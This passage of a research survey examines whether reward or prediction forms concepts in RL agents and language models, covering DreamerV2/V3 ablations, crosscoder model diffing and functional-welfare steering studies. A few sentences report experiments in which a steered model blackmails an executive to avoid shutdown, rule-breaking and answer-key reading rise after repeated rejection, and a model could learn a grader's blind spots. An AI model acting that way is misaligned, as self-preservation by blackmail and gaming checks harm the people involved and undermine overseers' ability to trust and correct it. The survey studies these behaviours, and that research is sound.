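The reward-only agent explored well and visited the objects repeatedly, but the probe could not recover their shapes or colors from its memory. A deeper probe did no better. Unlike most of Allchin's failed agents, this one succeeded at its task without keeping the information, which is better evidence that agents trained only on reward don't encode what their task doesn't require. SimCore's results fit the first view's claim about how concepts form, because the agent learned through prediction about properties that didn't affect its reward.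 However, the prediction loss stayed on throughout training, so the experiment doesn't show whether this knowledge would have faded if the loss had been turned off.

The contrastive agent's results suggest that the kind of prediction matters. It explored as well as SimCore did, but the probe decoded hardly more from it than from the reward-only agent. Perhaps a few coarse cues are enough to reject a frame from another episode, while drawing the next view requires representing the shape and color of everything in it. Das and colleagues found the same pattern in a second 3D environment without adjusting any settings.

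### Stopping one gradient at a time

DreamerV2, an agent that learns a world model and then trains inside it, allows a more direct comparison of the two signals. Separate outputs use the world model's internal state to reconstruct the current image, predict the reward and predict whether the episode will continue. The actor and critic train on sequences of states that the model generates, but their gradients never change how the model represents those states.

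*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) tested the effects of image and reward gradients on 55 Atari games. Stopping the image gradients lowered the score on 51 games, raised it on 3 and left 1 tied. Stopping the reward gradients lowered the score on 22 games, raised it on 15 and left 18 tied. On a scale where 1 equals the human world record, the full agent averaged 0.25, the agent without reward gradients 0.24 and the agent without image gradients 0.01.

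The reward gradients in this experiment came from predicting rewards. No version of the agent let the actor's reinforcement learning signal shape the representation, so the experiment compares two kinds of prediction and doesn't test what representation that signal could have produced. An agent can still learn a good model of an Atari game without reconstructing images, despite the collapse here. MuZero did so, although it used 20 billion frames compared with DreamerV2's 200 million. A later version of MuZero needed only 200 million frames but used eight times as much compute as DreamerV2.

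DreamerV2, which is trained partly to reconstruct images, did badly at Video Pinball, where the ball occupies a single pixel. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction loss does little to make the model represent the ball, even though it is the most important object in the game.

The next version, DreamerV3, kept the reconstruction loss. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) report in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* that it was the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a sequence of easier tasks.

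By 2026, several groups had replaced reconstruction with losses that compare internal representations, and the agents still performed well. In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) trained the model's state to match a compressed version of the current image while penalizing redundant features. Their agent was competitive with DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and did much better when the objects that mattered were smaller, such as a target a third of its usual size. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes an agent that instead predicts the compressed version of the next image. This agent beat reconstruction-based agents on 3D tasks that require memory and planning, and matched them on standard control.

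*Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) used a similar loss on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft that scores agents on how many kinds of achievement they unlock. The agent scored 16.2%, which is statistically indistinguishable from DreamerV3's 14.5%. It scored 3.2% without the prediction loss, and 12.7% with that loss but no reward gradients. Reward prediction therefore contributed visibly on Crafter, though much less than predicting the next representation did. These variants show that an agent can do without reproducing pixels, but they still rely on a training signal from the observations, and performance falls sharply without it.

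In all these experiments, task reward still influenced the world model, because it guided the agent's behavior and so determined what the agent saw. Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) removed that influence too in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*. Their agents explored to earn intrinsic rewards, such as a reward for encountering something the agent had failed to predict. Gradients from the task reward changed neither the world model nor the exploration policy. Keller and colleagues then trained a new actor for each task entirely inside the finished model.

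On 25 simulated movement tasks, many of the exploration methods produced models good enough to match the performance of agents trained with the task reward. On Craftax, a faster version of Crafter, the best method reached only 51% of that performance. The model may have represented the game poorly, or curiosity may have rarely taken the agent to the later stages, where there was more to learn. If the second explanation is right, task reward helps concepts form by leading the agent to situations it can then learn about through prediction.

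### Wear and fouling in a jet engine

Prediction and reward can also each form some of the concepts in a single domain. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?*, a 2026 study, uses a simulated turbofan engine whose true condition the experimenters know. The engine's parts wear out slowly, and fouling, a buildup of dust and deposits on the parts, masks this wear in the sensor readings. The agent can clear the fouling through maintenance.

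An agent trained with PPO tracked the fouling, because its policy had to react to it, but discarded information about the wear. A network trained with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts representations of data rather than the raw data, recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling.

Neither training signal was better for every concept. Someone who wanted an agent to care about the engine's long-term condition would find no useful concept of wear in the PPO agent, however well it performed. The predictive network had that concept but lacked a useful concept of fouling, which the policy needed. This may be partly because wear drifts steadily and is easy to forecast, while fouling drops suddenly whenever the agent chooses to clean.

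The experimenters then trained the JEPA network first, froze it and trained PPO on top. This agent earned as much of the standard reward as one trained with PPO throughout, and it represented wear better. The equal reward is surprising if the frozen network contained no information about fouling. Either enough information about fouling remained for the policy to use, or the standard reward depends on fouling less than the PPO agent's representation suggests.

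Reward training also produces different representations depending on the algorithm. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) compared PPO with DQN, a method that learns Q-values, on a navigation task where the two performed about equally well. DQN's representations ignored differences between situations that are equivalent under a symmetry of the task, while PPO's were invariant to symmetries in the actions. An experiment with a single RL algorithm therefore can't separate the effects of reward from those of the algorithm.

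### Why prediction can miss a variable

The turbofan results show that a network can leave out a variable even though its training data contain information about it. *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (Vakalis, 2026) distinguishes reachability, admission and assignment. A variable is reachable if the information behind some training signal is enough to identify it. It is admitted if a simple probe can recover it from the trained model's state. Assignment is which route the model actually uses for a variable it could have learned in more than one way. For example, an agent could learn the color of an alternating lamp by looking at it, or by remembering an earlier color and counting the steps since.

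Without reachability, extra training is useless, which is why learning to predict pure noise did not help Allchin's agents.

To study which variables enter a model's state, Vakalis trained a DreamerV3-style model on images that encoded four hidden variables alongside a distracting pattern. The pattern varied so much that reconstruction mostly taught the model about the pattern. When one value target was added, a fixed mixture of the four variables, a probe explained only 10% of their variance. Training on all four variables as targets raised this to 77%. In further runs with one to four independent targets, the number of dimensions that entered the model's state matched the number of targets, even when the targets went through the model's value output. Giving a single target more weight did not add a second dimension.

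The number of independent rewards, which limited what Letcher and colleagues could recover from Q-values, may therefore also limit what a network learns, but only for variables it has not already learned from prediction. In another environment, where every frame showed the four variables clearly, the model learned all four from reconstruction alone. A value target added nothing to the representation, and a model with a single value target earned at least 90% as much reward as one with the full set.

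Prediction can also fail without a distracting pattern. In a further environment, each episode had its own coefficient θ, which determined how strongly one measurement carried over into the next. The simplest process of this kind is

x_(t+1) = θx_t + noise

The measurement drifts slowly when θ is close to 1, while values of θ near 0 make each measurement almost unrelated to the one before. A single measurement isn't enough to estimate θ, but a long episode is, because the average of x_t · x_(t+1) is about θ times the average of x_t². A simple regression on these products explained 81% of the variance in θ, which confirms that the training data contained the information.

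Vakalis trained five models to predict the next token in this environment, and probes could not recover θ from any of them. Knowing θ would have helped the models very little. A model that ideally used the whole history to infer θ would have had a total prediction loss only 0.32% to 0.35% lower than one that used the current frame alone.

Vakalis then added an output trained to predict θ itself, keeping the data and the amount of training the same. In one run, a probe of the model's state explained 78% of the variance in θ on new episodes. A second run memorized its training episodes and learned a general estimate only after Vakalis increased the weight of the new loss tenfold. The ordinary prediction loss stayed in about the same range throughout, so a developer watching only that loss could not have told which models had learned θ.

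This evidence is exploratory and comes from one artificial environment. A model trained without reward did learn a different hidden parameter from patterns over time, so prediction doesn't always miss variables of this kind. Still, the case quantifies a weakness of the first view, which is that training on prediction can miss distinctions that do little to improve predictions. If an agent's reward depended heavily on such a distinction, training on reward might teach it to the agent, as training on value targets did in the experiment with the four variables.

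A model that can learn a concept from two sources doesn't necessarily use the one that lowers its training loss more. Vakalis made a parameter available both from single frames and from how a system responded to known inputs over time, then measured how much the training loss rose without each source. Removing the frames raised the loss more in one setting, and removing the responses raised it more in the other. Vakalis predicted that the model would switch sources between the settings, but it relied on the frames in both. When the frames were blocked, the model learned the parameter from the responses, and a probe explained 90% of the variance, so the responses were a usable source. A model that reads a concept from a visible cue may fail to represent it when the cue is missing, even if its training data offered a more dependable source.

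Whether a network learns a variable can also depend on chance. In a related experiment, Vakalis ran the same training 20 times at a point where models were just beginning to learn from the responses. Nine of the runs crossed the probe's threshold.

### Having a concept without pursuing it

Adding prediction gave SimCore's agent a concept of color without giving it a goal involving color. The agent could report an object's color in 81% of cases, but color never affected its reward, and nothing in the experiment suggests that it preferred red chairs to blue ones.

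A system may even fail to use a concept that its task requires. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models*, studied a planner that moves between two rooms. It picks actions to minimize the distance between the state it expects to reach and the goal state. The world model encoded position, but the directions that encoded it accounted for less than 1% of the squared distance, so the planner nearly ignored position and succeeded 1.7% of the time. When Li and colleagues used the same world model but measured distance along those directions alone, the planner succeeded 90.8% of the time.

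An agent's success at a task doesn't show what it is pursuing either. DreamerV3 reliably finds diamonds in Minecraft, but an agent could earn the same score by pursuing the diamond icon in its inventory, or whatever else its reward predictor had learned to associate with diamonds.

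## Whether reinforcement learning adds new concepts to language models

When RL changes a language model's behavior, the concept behind the change may be new or may date from pretraining. Suppose that after RL a model starts to refuse requests that would harm someone other than the user. At least four different changes could explain this:

| Change | The model before RL | What tests would find |
|---|---|---|
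| A new concept | Doesn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones | A newly trained probe fails before RL and works after it |
| A new combination | Represents harm, and represents who is affected, but doesn't put the two together | Probes find both parts before RL, but the combination only after it |
| A more accessible concept | Represents harm to others faintly, or in a form that later layers can't easily use | The same kind of probe works before RL and works better after it |
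| A new habit | Represents harm to others clearly, but its answers don't depend on it | Probes do equally well before and after, but editing the concept changes the answers only after RL |

The boundaries aren't sharp. If a model computes a combination often enough to give it a direction of its own, it seems fair to call it a new concept. But the differences matter for the dispute among the three views. Recruitment covers the last two rows, while a new concept would be evidence against the view that prediction forms the concepts and reward chooses among them.

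### One dictionary for two checkpoints

A probe can only find a concept that researchers have thought to look for. In October 2024, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a method that needs no such list. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes in the activations of two models on the same text and learns one dictionary of features for both. If f_k(x) is the strength of feature k on input x, the crosscoder reconstructs the two sets of activations as

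base: Σ f_k(x) d_k + b

tuned: Σ f_k(x) d′_k + b′

Both lines use the same feature strengths, but each model has its own constant and its own direction for each feature, d_k or d′_k. A concept can therefore count as one feature even if its direction rotated during fine-tuning. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. The penalty favors explaining each input with few features.

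The lengths also show which model a feature belongs to. A common score is

‖d′_k‖ / (‖d_k‖ + ‖d′_k‖)

If both lengths are 1, the score is 0.5 and the models share the feature. If they are 0.2 and 1.8, the score is 0.9 and the feature belongs mostly to the tuned model.

The penalty can make a concept the base model already has look new. With squared error and a penalty weight of 2, the best reconstruction of a contribution of size c has size c − 1, or zero if c is below 1. Suppose a refusal concept contributes 3 to the tuned model's activations and 0.8 to the base model's. The crosscoder reconstructs these as 2 and 0, so the feature scores 1 even though the base model has the concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls this complete shrinkage. It also describes latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents the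 same concept with one feature in the tuned model and different features in the base model.

To detect both problems, they find the amount of a supposedly new feature that best fits the base model's activations and divide it by the amount that best fits the tuned model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is specific to the tuned model and near 1 if both models have it equally. In the Gemma 2 2B models, a standard crosscoder labeled 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat version, and most of them had one of these problems. A crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, without penalizing their size, largely avoided both problems.

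The features that passed the check include some that represent false information and several that represent different reasons to refuse a request. These value-relevant features are some of the best evidence that post-training forms such concepts. But Minder and colleagues compared only the base model with the finished chat model, so we can't tell from their result whether RL or imitation produced the features.

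Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to respond to many unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Newer crosscoder designs do better on small changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes one for narrow fine-tuning that found features with a causal effect on behavior in all ten test models.

### What imitation and reward each add

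Shi, Han and colleagues used crosscoders to compare SFT and RL in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (April 2026). They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 math problems. The SFT copies imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The RL copies learned through GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples several answers to each problem and calculates each answer's advantage relative to their average reward. The reward depended only on the final answer.

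RL improved math more than SFT did and preserved more of the models' other abilities. Qwen2.5-7B scored 77.6% on a test of common sense before training, 76.1% after RL and 30.1% after SFT.

In crosscoders trained on each model's middle layer, most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training. SFT produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some close to 1, and left others that existed almost only in the base model. RL produced very few features near either end of the scale. Shi and colleagues present these results as histograms and don't count the features in each tail. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and when they trained one crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL versions together.

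Complete shrinkage and latent decoupling both make features look new when they aren't, so they can't explain why RL appeared to add so little, though they may have inflated the figures for SFT. The training setup is a bigger concern, because SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL did and examples from a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. The crosscoders were also trained on web text and another model's reasoning, so they could have missed a feature that is active mainly when the RL model writes its own solutions.

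Shi and colleagues then looked at questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model did not. Across five tests, they selected features that were more active in the RL model on these questions, 50 for the smaller Qwen model and 16 for the larger. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Strengthening them made the base models answer 13% to 56% correctly. They conclude that the base models already had the knowledge but didn't activate it.

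That would mean RL contributed a new habit, but the second experiment is weaker evidence than it seems. The base model had failed every question in it, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only raise its score. Random guessing among four options would answer 25% of the questions correctly, and several of the reported gains are smaller than that. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with randomly chosen features.

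RL does seem to add features when the reward requires something the base model doesn't do. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) studied a version of Qwen2.5-3B that RL had taught to call software tools in a fixed format. Strengthening one feature exclusive to the RL model made that model name a suitable tool 65 percentage points more often on 40 prompts. The method reserves part of the feature dictionary for each model, so the existence of exclusive features is not itself a finding. The exclusive features most specific to tool use mostly detected the template of a tool call, while part of the signal for choosing a tool lay in features that both models shared.

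When Shportko and colleagues passed the base model's activations through the crosscoders, the model named a suitable tool 6.8% of the time, up from zero, but never used the required format. Some of that gain may have come from the crosscoders, which had also learned from the RL model's activations.

### Seeing and using what is seen

*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (October 2026) gives a clearer case of a concept becoming more accessible. Zhang, Liao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which processes both images and text, to act in four environments, including Sokoban and FrozenLake (a grid with holes to avoid). At 11 checkpoints, the first taken before this training, they trained new probes to answer questions about the image, such as how many holes it shows.

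| Probe accuracy (%) | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, throughout training | 66–69 | 21–24 |
| Language layer 17, before and after RL | 81 → 92 | 48 → 64 |
| Language layer 35, before and after RL | 81 → 86 | 46 → 61 |

The language layers receive the image only through the vision encoder, so any information about the image that a probe can read from layer 17 must also be in the encoder's output, in a form that the encoder's probe couldn't use. RL made this information easier to read in the layers that determine the answer. Zhang and colleagues caution that the encoder's representations may still have changed, because a probe's accuracy can stay the same when representations change.

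The untrained model also made little use of what it represented. It answered 29% of the FrozenLake questions correctly, although a probe could read the answer from layer 17 in 81% of cases. During RL, the model's attention shifted slightly from text to images. When Zhang and colleagues imposed a similar shift on the untrained model without changing its weights, its accuracy rose to 34% on FrozenLake and by 1 to 3 percentage points in the other environments. RL improved accuracy by up to about 11 points, so the shift in attention probably accounts for some of the gain but not all.

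### Building procedures from familiar steps

The strongest evidence that RL can produce something new comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026). Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe trained a small language model from scratch on an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly what its pretraining contained. Each rule in the grammar pairs a letter with a string, and either can replace the other. If "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". They pretrained the model on long chains of these single-step replacements in both directions.

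In RL, the model had to reduce a long string to one target letter. It earned a reward if its steps had the right format and ended in that letter, whether or not each step obeyed the grammar. It could write only 256 tokens, too few to solve the harder problems one step at a time. To solve them, it had to combine steps, for instance by going straight from "bae" to "a".

At the two hardest of five levels, the pretrained model solved none of 16 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After RL, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, although RL had trained it only on the three easier levels. During RL, the model first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations it began to combine them, and by about iteration 12,500, combined steps were more common than single ones. By the end of training, most of the combinations it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

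The pretrained model failed all 16,384 attempts, but its true success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 5,500. Even at that rate, the procedure would have been of little practical use, and RL made it reliable.

Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts worked less well, because those attempts often included invalid shortcuts. GRPO also learns from failures. Ignoring some details of the algorithm, it strengthens a pattern if

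(share of successes with the pattern) − (share of failures with the pattern)

is positive, and weakens it if the difference is negative. Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The difference is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so GRPO weakens the shortcut, while imitation copies it along with the rest of the successful attempt.

What the model could learn through RL depended on its pretraining data. When that data contained fewer contractions, the model never reliably learned to combine them. Abdulsalam and colleagues then raised the number of contractions without making them follow one another as often, and the model still did poorly. The model needed to see contractions in sequence during pretraining, as parts of a longer reduction.

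A repeat of the experiment trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits. SFT first taught the model to remove one gate at a time, using meaningless symbols for the gates. After RL, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four levels where removing one gate at a time would exceed the token limit. It correctly used the two shortcuts that training had required in all 42 circuits where they applied, with different variable names each time. It also simplified "X or (Y xor Y)" to X in 7 of 9 cases, although training had never required this, but it did not simplify "(X and Y) or X" to X in any of 11 cases.

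The transfer suggests that the model learned something more general than a list of strings, perhaps that it can drop a part whose value never changes. This could count as a new concept, but Qwen3-4B's pretraining data probably included Boolean algebra, so RL may have taught the model to use a concept it already had. Its failure on the last shortcut, a standard textbook identity, is some evidence against simple recall. Because Abdulsalam and colleagues audited the models' written steps but did not probe their activations, the study is stronger evidence for new combinations in behavior than for new internal concepts.

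### Promoting rare chess moves

Experiments with chess models show that the effect of RL can vary greatly within one model. In another July 2026 study, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues pretrained models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then rewarded them for solving puzzles.

If RL only made a model more confident in its existing preferences, the new probability of each move would be proportional to the old one raised to some power. With a power of 2, moves at 60%, 30% and 10% would end up at 78%, 20% and 2%, in the same order. In a 50-million-parameter model, a rule of this kind explained 56% of the variation in the moves' log-probabilities after 750 steps of RL.

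On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also strengthened wrong moves. This helps explain why the models became more likely to solve a puzzle on the first attempt, while the larger ones were hardly more likely to solve it at least once in 16 attempts.

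When a move's probability rises from 2% to 50%, the model's behavior changes a lot, but the model may have represented the move's merits all along. Shen and colleagues measured move probabilities and the models' written reasoning, which can't distinguish a new concept from a new habit. They also found that the models' prediction error at the end of pretraining was closely related to their performance after RL, with rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value. This fits the first view, though better pretraining could also help by making successful attempts more common.

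### Subgoals learned by prediction

Prediction can teach a model to represent goals, which are closer to values than chess moves are. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) recorded agents that visited colored locations in a set order. They then trained sequence models to predict the agents' next actions and observations, without rewards or labels for the agents' destinations.

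Kobayashi and colleagues found that a linear probe could read an agent's current subgoal in a grid world from the model's activations. The probe became more accurate as the agent's path made its destination clearer. They also learned a small adjustment to the activations for each subgoal, and applying these adjustments in a new order made the model complete longer tasks than any in its training data. This supports a step in Turner's diamond proposal, where an agent comes to represent what people want because that helps it predict where they will go.

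Reward alone was not enough to exploit these representations. Kobayashi and colleagues' attempt to apply GRPO to the model's actions failed because the model had only about a one-in-a-million chance of completing a new task and earning a reward. They then trained a second network to steer the frozen model's activations. Without labels, this network learned to switch its adjustments when the agent changed subgoals. RL succeeded when it chose among these adjustments instead of individual actions. When they trained the two networks together from the start, the subgoal structure did not appear and RL failed.

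The model therefore already had the concept of a subgoal, but standard RL couldn't reinforce its use because the model made no successful attempts to reward. Whether RL recruits a concept depends on how the model already behaves as well as on whether it has the concept.

### From reasoning skills to values

Most of these studies based the reward on an answer, a move or a format, so they give only indirect evidence about concepts such as harm or fairness. They suggest that RL mostly uses and combines what the model has already learned. This should be even more likely for common moral concepts, because people write about harm constantly, whereas no text explains an invented grammar.

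The argument is weaker for distinctions that affect reward but rarely appear in text, such as what a particular grader accepts. Pretraining can supply component concepts like tests, approval and common mistakes, but not the blind spots of a grader that developers built afterward. If a model earned reward by finding those blind spots, training would encourage it to represent them, much as the tool-using model came to represent a template. If the grader usually accepts honest answers, training could reinforce either the new concept of what it accepts or the older concept of honesty, because relying on either would usually earn reward.

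## Whether reward reuses value-laden representations from pretraining

Suppose a language model is rewarded for reaching a tile in a maze, which has no obvious connection with failure, distress or moral character. If this training still makes the model draw on concepts of good and bad that it learned from text, then training with reward reuses value-laden concepts even when the task does not require them. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 looked for this reuse in concepts of success and failure, emotions, and the characters a model can play.

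### Reward in a neutral maze

In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained several language models with RL in a maze made of emoji, where the model picked one of four directions each turn. They chose emoji with no strong emotional associations: a triangular ruler, a card index and a receipt. In one version, the model earned 20 points for reaching the ruler, lost 10 for landing on a card index, and lost 0.1 for each step onto a receipt.

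After training, they averaged the model's activations separately over moves that led to the rewarded tile, the punished tile and the neutral tile. If we call these averages g, m and p, the reward and punishment vectors are

v_reward = g − (m + p)/2

v_punish = m − (g + p)/2

Without the neutral moves, the vectors would be g − m and m − g, which point in opposite directions and so have a cosine of −1. Even with the neutral moves, the method makes the vectors partly opposed, since three averages that were equally far apart and otherwise unrelated would give a cosine of −0.5. Han and colleagues' vectors were more opposed than that, with a cosine of about −0.85. They also tried subtracting only p from g and from m, which would give +0.5 for unrelated averages, and the vectors still pointed in opposite directions. The trained model seems to represent neutral moves as roughly between good and bad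 ones.

Outside the maze, the punishment vector behaved like a representation of things going badly. It promoted words about failure and impossibility, and it aligned with the model's representations of negative emotions. Adding it to the activations made the model describe itself more negatively, express less confidence, backtrack excessively in its reasoning and refuse harmless requests. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors also tracked whether the model was right on math problems and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This held even among answers given with similar confidence, so the vectors reflect more than confidence.

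Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

The most important control swapped the emoji that earned reward and punishment. The effects reappeared, so they depended on the reward and not on a hidden association with rulers. The effects also held across RL algorithms, model sizes and model families, with and without instruction tuning, and whether training changed all the weights or only a small added set.

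An outside replication, *functional-wellbeing* by the developer davidafrica, had more mixed results. It reports a cosine of −0.86 for Qwen3-14B, −0.54 for Qwen3-4B and +0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, which never mastered the maze. If the vectors came from the same subtraction, −0.54 is only slightly more negative than unrelated averages would give. But early in Qwen3-14B's training the cosine was well above that level, at +0.15, perhaps because the model still represented the two special tiles as more like each other than like ordinary ones. Learning the maze then brought the cosine down to −0.86.

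### Steering models that never saw the maze

These results alone don't rule out that RL built a new axis. To test this, Han and colleagues added the vectors from maze-trained models to the activations of models that had never trained on the maze. Sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusals shifted in the same way. The effects also appeared in models that had only been pretrained.

Adding a vector v to the features changes the logit by w·v. If adding v changes the old model's behavior, that model's weights w must already have a component along v, and maze training can't have created those weights.

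Han and colleagues also extracted vectors from the untrained models as they moved through the maze. These vectors had little structure, and positive and negative emotions barely separated along them, though they separated clearly along the vectors from trained models. Recruitment would explain both results. In an untrained model, nothing links the ruler to success, so moving toward one doesn't activate the axis. Training then connects the ruler to the existing axis. Of the four changes described earlier, this looks most like a new habit.

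The steering test is good evidence that the axis existed before RL, but not that it accounts for most of what RL changed. Suppose the reward vector has length 10, with a component of 3 along an old good–bad direction and the rest in directions that don't affect the old model. Adding the vector to the old model would have the same effect as adding the old component alone, so steering would work even though 91% of the vector's squared length lay in other directions. Han and colleagues accept that functional welfare may be only part of what reward acts on. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, a survey by Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), cites a later study by Abdullah and colleagues, which found that before RL the axis had a small but reliable share of the representations that the model can put into words, and that RL amplified this share.

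The effect isn't specific to reward either, since it largely persisted when Han and colleagues replaced RL with SFT. This is not very surprising, because imitating a move sends the signal (a − p)w to the features, which is the reward signal with the advantage fixed at 1. Either method can teach a model to seek one tile and avoid another, and learning to do that may be what leads it to use the axis. The maze results therefore support a claim about post-training in general more than one about reward.

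Using the axis also doesn't seem to have made the models value the ruler emoji. Han and colleagues included some questions about the emoji in their sentiment tests, and the answers were unclear. Han considers this a null result and doubts that the models like the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but the team did not test this rigorously. A model can thus connect a tile to a general representation of success without acquiring a goal outside the game.

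### Whether models use the axis without steering

A model may respond when researchers push its activations along a direction that it otherwise uses little. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, tested for this in a text maze where wind carries the agent onto a tile worth +15 or −15 points. In some episodes, the landing tile is announced three moves earlier. They found a direction that separates good outcomes from bad ones in Qwen3-4B, then did the same in a copy they had trained with Han and colleagues' maze settings.

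| | Before maze training | After maze training |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the announcement's effect when the direction is removed at three layers | 2% | 19% |
| Direction's share in predicting the reward still to come | 3% | 38% |

Before maze training, pushing the activations along the direction by a natural amount changed 3.8% of the model's actions, compared with at most 1% for random directions. The direction could steer the model, even though removing it barely changed how the model responded to announcements. After training, the model's choices partly depended on it. This supports the idea that training led the model to use a direction that was already available, though most of the announcement's effect still did not depend on that direction.

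The comparison rests on one training run. Removing the direction before training had only a small effect, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the expected outcome, because *Refit the Probe* demonstrated that deleting a direction can leave the same information elsewhere. Li and colleagues checked that their trained copy reproduced the most negative cosine that Han and colleagues had reported (−0.948 against −0.947). But Davidafrica warns that early layers give strongly negative cosines in every model simply because the tiles are different emoji, which makes the match less reassuring.

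The direction reflects more than the outcome itself, because the model represents the same 15-point gain differently depending on whether the gain was announced beforehand. Even when Li and colleagues told the model its exact score change after the wind, a direction taken from announced outcomes worked much less well on unannounced ones. Before maze training, it kept 24% of its above-chance ability to tell good outcomes from bad, and after training it kept 40%.

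Jhaveri and colleagues found a similar gap between steered and natural states across the literature. For example, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg identified a "pain direction" in 25 models, which was about as clear in base models as in instruction-tuned ones. Steering along it raised the share of harmful choices from 0–4% to 25–75%, but when the context alone activated the direction, the models never chose the harmful option. Jhaveri and colleagues' own experiment shows that ordinary inputs can also have large effects. Without any steering, repeatedly rejecting Gemma 3 27B's answers made the model more likely to break rules and increased how often it read an answer key by 38 percentage points.

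Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, also found a related axis without RL training in a maze. They used 300 artificial conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from feedback of +1 or −1. To get the axis, they subtracted Qwen3-8B's activations just before the text satisfied the rule from its activations just after. Steering toward the high end of the axis made the model backtrack less on math problems, and steering toward the low end made it backtrack more.

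They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to train 50 copies of the model to prefer a particular word, such as "grapefruit", over other words in a list. The preferred word scored highest on the axis in 21% of trials before training and 36% after, although the training objective made no reference to the axis. However, steering to raise a listed word's value did not make the model pick it more often. The axis seems to reflect how confident the model is once it has chosen, not what leads it to choose. Qwen3-8B had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show which stage produced the axis.

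### Emotion concepts before and after post-training

Emotions provide a broader test. Representing them helps a model predict human writing, because a frustrated customer and a satisfied one write different messages. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, studied the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that varied a lot in emotionally neutral text.

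To test whether these vectors affect preferences, they had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (r = −0.74). Steering with "blissful" while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, these changes would turn an even choice between two activities into one where the model picks the steered activity 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

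In a test where the model could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive, steering it toward the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering it toward the "calm" vector reduced the rate to zero.

Sofroniew and colleagues then applied the same vectors to the base model and the post-trained model, measuring activations just before the assistant's reply. The two models' emotion activations correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training increased activation of "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" and decreased activation of "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful". The changes were similar for both kinds of prompt (r = 0.90), so post-training seems to have shifted the assistant's general tone more than its reactions to particular situations. The two models also had largely the same preferences among the 64 activities,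 except that the post-trained model had a weaker preference for misaligned and unsafe ones.

They conclude that the model probably inherits most of its emotion concepts from pretraining. The correlations support this, though the one for challenging prompts leaves more than half the variance unexplained. Because the comparison used the same vectors for both models, it also couldn't detect a concept that post-training had added, or a change in the direction of an existing one.

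The base model had probably learned about AI assistants as well. Its response to a question about being retired described it as an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so its pretraining data may have included text by or about earlier assistants. In that case, some of what the finished model inherited from the base model came from the post-training of those assistants.

Because Sonnet 4.5's post-training combined several methods, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward. In transcripts from its RL stage, the "frustrated" vector became active when a program didn't respond as the model expected, and the "panicked" vector when an interface was stuck or the data seemed contradictory. Reward can teach a policy to use a feature only while that feature is active, so these concepts met one condition for being reused.

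### When valence begins to affect choices

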